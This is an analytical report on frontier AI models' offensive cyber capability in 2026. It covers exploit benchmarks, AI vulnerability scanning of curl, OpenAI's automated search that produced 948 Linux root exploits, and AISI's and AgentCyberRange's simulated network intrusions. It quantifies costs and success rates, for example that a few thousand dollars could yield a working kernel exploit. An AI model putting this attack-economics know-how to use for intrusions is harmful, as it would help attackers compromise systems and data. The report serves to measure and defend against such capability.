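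The models captured many flags through flaws other than the ones supplied. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Occasionally it gave up on the supplied flaw and searched the program for another. The benchmark was designed to isolate exploitation, but it therefore measured some discovery too. When flags captured through any flaw are counted, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16. That fits the idea that its advantage lay mainly in exploiting a flaw it was required to use. However, some of the extra flags may reflect memory, because the programs were old versions whose other flaws were already public.

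The comparison was not perfectly even. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Each model had only one attempt per task. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. The two-hour score therefore understates the gap between those two models.

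Developers have since released more capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploit development. In September, Irregular reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which gives models security objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. These tasks require both discovery and exploitation, so the scores do not show which improved more.

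### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. It combined its collection of benchmarks into a single cyber index and fitted a straight line to the index over time. A model's lead in months is its height above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. If the line rose two points a month, a model 14 points above it would be seven months ahead.

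The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's smaller lead. Both estimates depend on the same trend line, so an error in the line would shift them together. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that the models were equally good.

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview came from people discussing different versions of it. Some outside tests used an early version, which performed much like GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's members received in April was considerably stronger. Several benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were also close to saturation, which hid the difference between the two models.

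Much of the seven-month lead comes from a few benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's own SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Mythos Preview's SCONE-bench score looks too high. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as having 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, based on Anthropic's remark that it exploited every vulnerability tested. Cheng and colleagues made that remark about an updated version with only 12 contracts. A perfect score on so few tasks is weak evidence, as it was on AISI's six longest tasks. Correcting this would probably reduce the estimated lead somewhat, but the large gaps on ExploitBench and ExploitGym would remain.

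### More recorded flaws, and more money to find them

Discovery is harder to assess. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This surge coincided with both a stronger model and more money, including Project Glasswing's credits and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak.

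The number of flaws found equals the money spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. May's total was 3.62 times the baseline. If spending had doubled, each dollar would have found 81% more flaws, and if it had risen tenfold, 64% fewer. Even a fall would not prove the new model was worse, because the easiest flaws are usually found first and each later dollar finds fewer. The rise can't be used to measure the model without knowing what the organisations spent.

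Several partners praised the model. Mozilla, for example, compared it to elite security researchers, though it said that Mythos Preview had not revealed entirely new classes of flaw. Epoch AI cautions that these partners had received free credits and were not neutral. Palo Alto Networks said it had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models, so it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular.

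### What the curl scans found

The best-known counterexample is curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the results of a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of code. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of them as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he allowed that it might do better on other software.

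curl is an unusually hard test. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Epoch AI inferred that these tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

The idea that little was left to find weakened in June, when the next curl release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI code scanning, found six of them, including the oldest security flaw anyone had reported in curl. That flaw must have been in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. The single finding in May therefore reflects the limits of one scan as well as the quality of curl's code.

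Something similar happened in August, when Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Within days, AISLE had submitted 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Stanislav Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but curl's maintainers decided which reports to accept. By October, AISLE had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, as Stenberg (2026) confirms in *A curl audit by Aisle*.

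AISLE's record is good evidence that a well-designed search can find flaws that a leading developer's tool misses. It isn't evidence that weaker models are better at discovery than Mythos Preview, because AISLE combines models from several developers, including Anthropic, with its own software and specialists. AISLE has not said what the August search cost, or how that compared with the scans that found nothing.

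### Small models and isolated code

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) reports that AISLE also extracted the relevant code for flaws Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small, cheap models, many of them open-weight. Anthropic had presented a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, as one of Mythos Preview's main achievements, and all eight models recognised it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one small model worked out the whole problem.

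The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE had told the models where to look and given them hints. Picking the right function out of a large program is a large part of finding a flaw. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not cover searching a whole program. In a later exchange about the essay, he called them "toy experiments" and pointed to AISLE's record on real software as the better evidence.

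A follow-up test exposed a more serious weakness. AISLE showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a vulnerability. Only one model judged both the flawed and the repaired code correctly every time.

An error rate like that would make a search of a whole program useless. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contained a vulnerability, a model that flagged all ten and two-thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The rate across a whole program should be lower, because repaired code is especially hard to tell from the flawed version. But even a 1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms for ten real flaws. Fort argues that the software around the model has to filter these out. That is reasonable, but it means that recognising a flaw in an extract is only a small part of the work.

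### Comparing models on a fixed budget

A fair test of discovery would give each model the same copy of a program, scaffold and budget. Maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them, and the evaluator would count the distinct vulnerabilities they accepted. The copy must be the same because fixing the flaws found in one search makes the next search harder. Mythos Preview, for example, examined curl after months of fixes prompted by other tools.

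Such a test would show how many of the flaws recorded in spring 2026 an older model could have found with the same money. If it could have found most of them, then keeping Mythos Preview from the public would have done little to limit discovery, though it may still have limited exploitation. Evaluators would need to try several budgets, since a cheap model may do better than an expensive one on a small budget but worse on a large one. Running the same models in both AISLE's scaffold and a simple one would also test Fort's claim that the system matters more than the model.

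Anthropic's crash tests come closest to comparing how well the models find flaws. In a later set of results that Epoch AI cites, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is far smaller here than in exploitation. However, the tests don't equalise spending, and many crashes have no security importance.

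The budget in a fixed-budget test should include the time people spend checking reports. Stenberg estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. If checking takes h hours per report and a share p of the reports are real vulnerabilities, each confirmed vulnerability takes h/p hours of checking. At four hours per report, checking takes 8 hours per confirmed vulnerability when half the reports are right and about 36 hours when 11% are.

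*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the 45 supposed vulnerabilities that a free Anthropic scanning service sent to curl in November 2026. The maintainers accepted five (11%), all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

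Of these 45 reports, 41 correctly described a bug worth fixing but only 5 correctly described a vulnerability, so the number of false positives depends on which is being counted. The vulnerability result is much worse than the 89% agreement Anthropic reported in April, but that figure came from reports already selected for severity and from experts working for Anthropic. Maintainers know how people use their software, and models seem to be poor at judging this.

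Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. A model that can build an exploit can show a maintainer that a flaw is dangerous, so the maintainer doesn't have to work that out. This would make better exploitation useful to defenders as well as attackers. It helps less with flaws that matter only in unlikely circumstances, and most reports to curl now describe such flaws.

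By autumn, curl's main maintainers could no longer keep up with the reports. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, a change that Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can now help assess these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before there is a fix.

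## OpenAI's automated search of the Linux kernel

Curl's maintainers still had to check what AI tools found and decide how to fix it. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for systems that would fix flaws as well as find them. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of this AI Cyber Challenge, calls it the largest competition so far for building such systems to be fully autonomous. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The finalists' systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, but none of the six in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

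Published success rates for the final differ because they use different denominators. Dividing by the 70 planted flaws gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA also published figures of 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Those higher figures match a division by 63, the number of challenges according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. (ARPA-H is the US government's health research agency.)

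DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, counting proving that a flaw existed and patching it as separate successes. The figure probably covers only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models. Total spending, including other computing, was $359,000. At $152 each, that would have paid for about 2,360 successes, more than seven teams could plausibly have scored on 72 flaws. The total comes to about $5,000 per flaw, although this includes work that the teams duplicated.

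DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for using their systems on important real software. By March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### From 2,308 candidates to 948 exploits

OpenAI focused on one program, the Linux kernel, and especially on flaws that allow *local privilege escalation*. These exploits give full administrator (root) control to someone who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user, so an outside attacker would first need another way to gain that access.

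OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) mentions 24 such exploits from its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. In July, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*. A run in mid-October reached 948. It used a then unreleased model, which OpenAI launched in November as GPT-6 Cyber and rated Critical for cybersecurity risk, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026).

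The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for the October run, which cost $1,213,430 in API credits (the fees for using a model through a developer's servers). The last column below divides that total by the output of each stage.

| Stage | Output | Share of candidates | Total cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | 2,308 candidate flaws | 100% | $526 |
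| Vulnerability validation | 1,724 reproduced flaws | 75% | $704 |
| Exploitability assessment | 948 flaws with working root exploits | 41% | $1,280 |
| Patch generation | 948 candidate patches | 41% | $1,280 |

A quarter of the candidates failed validation. Some were presumably mistakes, but others may have been real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger, so more than 75% of the candidates may have been real. Another 776 flaws passed validation but didn't yield a root exploit. Many flaws allow less damage than root access does, and the agents also built working demonstrations of 291 information leaks.

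The agents produced 1,169 working root exploits. OpenAI counted exploits that relied on the same flaw only once, which gave a headline figure of 948.

Developing a successful exploit cost $359 on average, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux site. The other $920 or so per flaw paid for finding and validating flaws, writing patches and, probably, failed attempts. An attacker who starts from a published flaw could avoid much of that expense.

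The July run cost $513,690, or about $3,090 per exploitable flaw. In October, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, or about 2.4 times as many per dollar. This may understate the improvement, because returns usually fall as spending rises and kernel developers had three more months to fix flaws. But the new model may account for only part of the improvement, because OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline between the two runs, and the two models may be priced differently for the same amount of text.

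### How the exploits fared on a hardened system

OpenAI tested the exploits on virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections on. This makes its results more realistic than most from ExploitGym, whose main test switches the defences off. But few of the exploits worked on a hardened system. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that 21 privilege-escalation exploits, about 2% of the 948, succeeded in the set-up for Google's kernelCTF contest, which leaves fewer parts of the kernel open to attack.

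OpenNET compares the average cost of $1,280 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that other hacking contests pay for a similar exploit. But for the 21 exploits that worked on the hardened system, the cost of the whole run comes to about $58,000 each, which is within the range of those prizes. A search designed for that system would probably have cost less, since most of the money in this one went on flaws that were no use there. Even so, the 21 exploits nearly match the contestants' total in kernelCTF, where OpenNET counts 26 successful privilege-escalation exploits in 2026 up to early November.

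OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos Preview's exploits relied on well-understood techniques. If the experts are right, models no longer depend entirely on known techniques, and defences designed against those techniques may stop a smaller share of attacks.

### What the figures leave out

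The $1.21 million doesn't include the wages of the engineers who built the pipeline or the researchers who review its output. Before OpenAI reports a flaw, a person checks the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, this would add $400 per flaw at four hours each, or $1,600 at two working days each, which is more than the $1,280 spent on computing. Both review times are plausible, since curl's founder estimates that a report takes hours to days to assess.

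The number of flaws the agents missed is also unknown. They searched about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel's code, which they picked because a flaw there was more likely to matter. The other 93% therefore probably contains fewer serious flaws per line. Even within the 7%, OpenAI has no total number of flaws to compare with 948, unlike the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers, who knew the total because they had planted the flaws themselves.

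A second search of the same code would allow a rough estimate. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these appear in both, the total is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two runs each found 948 flaws and had 700 in common, the estimated total would be about 1,284, and each run would have missed about a quarter of that total. Two runs of the same model would not be independent, because both would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

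The cost per flaw may also be quite different for other software. The kernel suits this kind of search because an agent can easily tell whether it has gained root access, whereas there is no such simple test for a flaw in a login page. A smaller or more thoroughly checked program might contain too few flaws to justify the cost of searching it.

### Assessing a pipeline instead of a model

A model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of what a pipeline built around it can do, because later stages can discard wrong answers that would lower the score on a benchmark. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 flaws and only 100 are real. If validation keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 99% of the others, it passes on 90 real flaws and 9 false alarms. The share of correct reports rises from 10% to 91% with no change to the model. A pipeline could use the small models that raised many false alarms in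 AISLE's tests in this way, but only if its validation is reliable. If validation rejected only 80% of the false reports, it would pass on 180 of them, twice as many as the real flaws.

DARPA saw evidence in its competition that finding a flaw may also help a system write a patch where other methods of generating code struggle. A benchmark that tests only patching could therefore underestimate how well a model would patch flaws in a pipeline that also finds them.

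Speed depends on how many agents run at once. OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 flaws within 30 hours, or almost one a minute, though no single agent had to work that fast. An organisation with enough money can run thousands of tasks in parallel, and a model's time horizon does not reflect this speedup.

A modest success rate is also enough when a system can make many attempts. The agents examined 5,034 sections of code at an average cost of $241 each. About 19% of the sections produced a root exploit, assuming none contained more than one exploitable flaw. At that rate, searching ten randomly chosen sections would cost about $2,400 and have an 88% chance of producing at least one exploit (1 − 0.81¹⁰). The real chance would be lower, because flaws tend to cluster and some sections probably produced several exploits. Still, an attacker with a comparable system could get one working exploit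 without spending the $1.2 million that the full search cost.

A better model can improve every stage, and these improvements multiply. The number of exploits is

E = C × v × x

where C is the number of candidates, v is the share that the agents reproduce, and x is the share of reproduced flaws that they turn into root exploits. For the October run, this is 2,308 × 0.747 × 0.55, or about 948. If a new model raised all three numbers by 20%, the pipeline would produce 1.2³ times as many exploits, an increase of 73%. There are limits to this, because v and x cannot exceed 1. Even if every candidate were real and exploitable, the October search could have produced only 2,308 exploits. Any further growth would have to come from finding more candidates.

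The available results loosely fit this account. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about 1.5 times GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1%. Between July and October, the number of exploitable flaws found per dollar rose by a factor of 2.4. Improvements that multiply would produce a larger gain for the whole pipeline than for exploitation alone, as seen here. But the July run used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.6 Cyber, and changes to the pipeline could explain some of the difference.

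Running an older model through the October pipeline on the same kernel and with the same budget would show how much the new model contributed. To explain what drove performance in the AI Cyber Challenge, *SoK* drew on design documents, source code, records of the systems' runs and discussions with all the finalist teams. Outsiders would need similar access to OpenAI's system to judge it as thoroughly.

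### From candidate patches to installed fixes

OpenAI's agents wrote a candidate patch for each of the 948 flaws, but the kernel's maintainers decide what goes into Linux. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches by early November, starting with the most serious flaws. By the end of the ten days OpenAI spent running the system and analysing its results, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel. Patches for another 43 were in preparation, and 299 flaws were under public discussion.

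Those 61 fixes cover about 6% of the 948 flaws. They include work that other developers did independently, so maintainers may have accepted far fewer than 61 of OpenAI's own patches. Other people were apparently finding some of the same flaws, so OpenAI probably could not have kept those flaws from attackers just by staying silent. The remaining 545 flaws were in none of these three groups.

Reviewing a patch can be harder than confirming an exploit, which either gains root access or fails. A patch may block one exploit while leaving another route to the same flaw, or break something that worked before. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) describes this work from the point of view of a developer of Gentoo, a Linux distribution. After discarding junk reports, developers still have to judge how serious each remaining one is and whether the suggested fix is sound. Górny adds that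 some of these judgements require a lot of expertise, and that users may disagree with the result.

OpenAI has tried to take some of this work off maintainers. In its Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding, remove duplicates and help to write patches. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still produce many false positives, which can add to the maintainers' backlog. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that a similar pilot by GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

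Good checking removes false reports, but the real flaws still need fixing. If kernel maintainers could handle 20 extra security fixes a week, the 887 flaws that were still unfixed would take them about 44 weeks, even if nobody found any more. OpenAI could repeat its search many times before then. Beyond some point, spending more on discovery makes the list of known flaws longer without making anyone safer, and the money would do more good paying people to review and test patches.

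Kernel maintainers were already under strain. In December 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the kernel's long-term versions, told his colleagues that "it's been a rough year". By his figures, security fixes were up 500% from 2025 and all accepted changes were up 40%, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026). He did not define a security fix, and the kernel's own list of numbered vulnerabilities grew less, by a factor of about 3.7. He was describing the whole year's work and did not single out OpenAI's search. The figures show that maintainers can handle far more fixes than they did in 2025, but they don't measure how many extra hours this took or how long maintainers can keep it up.

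The pressure extends beyond Linux. According to Google figures cited by The Hacker News, monthly vulnerability disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says researchers are sending private vulnerability reports "at record scale" on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. Many open-source developers rely on other projects' code, so they may have to deal with flaws in that code as well as their own.

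Delays in fixing flaws are also becoming more dangerous. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a widely used web library for the programming language OCaml, publicly proposed a fix for a security flaw. Within minutes, his web server's logs showed someone probing for that exact flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) adds that his AI agents could find the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. This is one maintainer's experience, but it suggests that public discussion of 299 kernel flaws could help attackers long before every patch is ready.

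An accepted patch protects people only once it reaches the version of the software they use. Developers normally fix the main version first and then have to copy the fix into older versions still in use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into released versions that never received the fix. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, and attackers can learn where to look from the published fix. Owners then have to install the update on each machine, so the 61 flaws fixed in the main kernel could remain exploitable on many machines for months.

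## The first UK cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A Linux exploit like the ones OpenAI's agents wrote gives an ordinary user full control of one machine. An attacker who wants a company's customer records usually has to move through several machines to reach them, collecting passwords and working out where the records are. In spring 2026, AISI published results from two cyber ranges that test whether models can carry out attacks this long.

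### Two networks with a planted route

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. McFadyen and colleagues describe the model's goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and do some reverse engineering. The full route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest exercise in its suite of short tasks.

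Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The range also contains ordinary office systems, which the model has to get through first. It proved harder than The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, since the first model to finish that range could not finish Cooling Tower.

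In both ranges, the attacker starts inside a network that nobody defends. AISI's specialists planted vulnerabilities along a route from the starting point to the goal, so they know the attack is possible and can recognise each step the model completes. A real network may have no usable route, or several that nobody knows about. A model that takes an unplanned shortcut through a range could receive less credit than it deserves.

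### From 16 steps to a finished attack

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had finished in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts.

Those ten attempts must have been very uneven. They total about 220 steps, 96 of them from the three complete runs. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. The three complete runs therefore produced about four-fifths of the six-step gap between the models. Perhaps a few hard steps around the middle of the route stopped most attempts, and those that got past them could usually continue to the end.

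Mythos Preview's three completions matter more than its average, because a model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average without stealing data.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

The earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower is easy to misread. It got stuck in the office systems, so AISI learned almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment. If p₁ is the chance of getting through the office systems, and p₂ is the chance of completing the industrial part from there, the chance of finishing is

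p = p₁ × p₂

When p₁ is close to zero, so is p, whatever the value of p₂. The newer version's three successes show that it can complete the industrial part, but not how reliably. Its success rate on that part could be anywhere from 30%, if all ten attempts got past the office systems, to 100%, if only three did. An evaluator could measure p₂ directly by starting some attempts on the industrial side of the network.

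### How much ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts, luck has a large effect on the score. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability p. An exact 95% interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very unlikely. For three successes in ten, the lower end is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 3 to k = 10

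This gives a p of about 7%. The upper end is about 65%, the value at which three or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time.

| Model | Range | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
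| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap between 26% and 65%. Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the results directly. The two versions had nine successes between them. If they were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of an improvement. Cooling Tower strengthens that evidence somewhat, because only the newer version finished it.

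The gap between Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos Preview is also less certain than it looks. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. The step averages add little evidence, because most of the difference comes from Mythos Preview's same three successful runs. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 by a wide margin in tests of exploit development, which is better evidence that it was ahead.

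More attempts would help, and they are fairly cheap. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. A full run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 84 attempts at that price would cost about $7,000, though Mythos Preview may cost more per token.

However, repeating the same test can't show how well a model would do on a different network. The intervals only cover chance variation between attempts. A model might finish The Last Ones every time because it is good at exploiting that network's particular weaknesses, and then fail on another company's network of the same size.

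### Scores at different token budgets

AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and this total includes the model's own history, which the model rereads on every turn. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, the budget is enough for about 1,000 turns. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes. A larger budget gives the model more turns, but the summary may omit a password the model saw several hundred turns earlier.

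How two models compare can depend on the token budget. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI compared. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. An evaluator who stopped both models there would have rated them about equal. With the full budget, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, an older model.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI and Irregular ran on their shorter tasks. Older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens or turns, but frontier models released from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluations with low limits therefore understate the difference between older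 and newer models.

The token budget could also decide whether a developer thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every doubling of the budget raised the success rate equally, each would add about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would score about 16% with 8 million tokens. An evaluator could correctly report any of these three figures, but a reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell whether the model is weak or ran out of tokens.

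The same problem affects comparisons over time on The Last Ones. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o only 10 million tokens per attempt, a tenth of Mythos Preview's budget, so a gap between their final scores would reflect both skill and budget. Comparing every model at 10 million tokens is fairer, although it leaves out whatever the newer models achieved with more tokens.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few for some models. The earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues later tested five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

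By their definition, a model has levelled off if its score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step range, that means going from 50 million to 100 million tokens added less than a tenth of a step to the average. A model can't complete a fraction of a step, so none of the newer Mythos Preview's attempts can have gained a step after 50 million tokens. Any attempt still unfinished at 50 million tokens was stuck, and more tokens alone would probably not have helped.

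An attacker would also care about the cost. Irregular recommends calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

At $85 per attempt, a 30% success rate gives about $283 per success, and a 60% rate gives about $142. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success is lowest at a moderate budget per attempt. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, and with a very large one, much of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong.

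A full run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, and the extra runs would achieve little if they all stalled at about the same step.

### AgentCyberRange and its eight open networks

Other researchers could not run AISI's ranges. In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues released *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark with eight ranges that anyone can download. It has two stages, which they score separately.

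In the web stage, a model receives the address of a web application and searches it for vulnerabilities. The 15 applications are real and contain 110 vulnerabilities in total. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days, and the researchers planted the other 36. In the network stage, the model receives only the address of one or more entry points. It has to break in and then take over as many of the internal machines as it can. The eight networks have 156 internal machines in total, or about 20 each, so each network is similar in size to The Last Ones. Only 43 of the machines are part of an attack chain, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting systems.

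The table gives the share of web vulnerabilities each model exploited and the share of target machines it took over when given no hints. The average over three attempts estimates pass@1, and pass@3 counts everything a model achieved in at least one of them.

| Model | Web, average | Web, at least once in three | Network, average | Network, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
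| Opus 4.7 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Opus 4.7 in the web stage but compromised about twice as many machines in the network stage. Long attacks may separate strong models better than single flaws do. However, the two models used different scaffolds, and Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue.

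GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack on AISI's range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Its 32% score in the network stage of AgentCyberRange measures partial progress instead. It took over an average of fewer than two of the roughly five target machines in each network. The best models took over nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others, so an evaluator who had built only one of these networks could have judged the same model either very capable or barely capable.

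The limits on each attempt were tighter than AISI's. In the network stage, a model had two hours and could take at most 500 actions. GLM-5.1's attempts lasted 111 minutes on average. When attempts run this close to the time limit, a slow server could lower a model's score. Lee and Brumley set no time limit in ExploitBench for this reason.

### Where the models lost their way

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with hints to see which parts of an attack were hardest. Telling GPT-5.5 which web addresses contained flaws doubled its average score, from 16% to 32%. Also telling it the type of each flaw raised the score only to 33%, so most of the difficulty was in finding where the flaws were. Without hints, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

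In the network stage, a map of the network barely changed GPT-5.5's score, but a map together with a list of specific weaknesses raised it from 32% to 46%. Without that list, models spent many of their steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. They also often took over a machine but failed to search it properly for passwords to the next one. Even PentestGPT-V2, an agent with a scaffold built specifically for hacking, had the same trouble on cases that none of the other systems had solved.

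The same model's results could vary considerably between attempts. In one network, GPT-5.5 tried to break into a service with a standard tool and failed, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own exploit.

Over three attempts at the web stage, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different vulnerabilities, 17 of them more than once. Its average score implies 53 successes in total, so it must have exploited 14 vulnerabilities once, 12 twice and 5 in all three attempts. On average, a single attempt exploited a little over half of the 31. One scan that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that an application is safe, as the repeated scans of curl also suggest.

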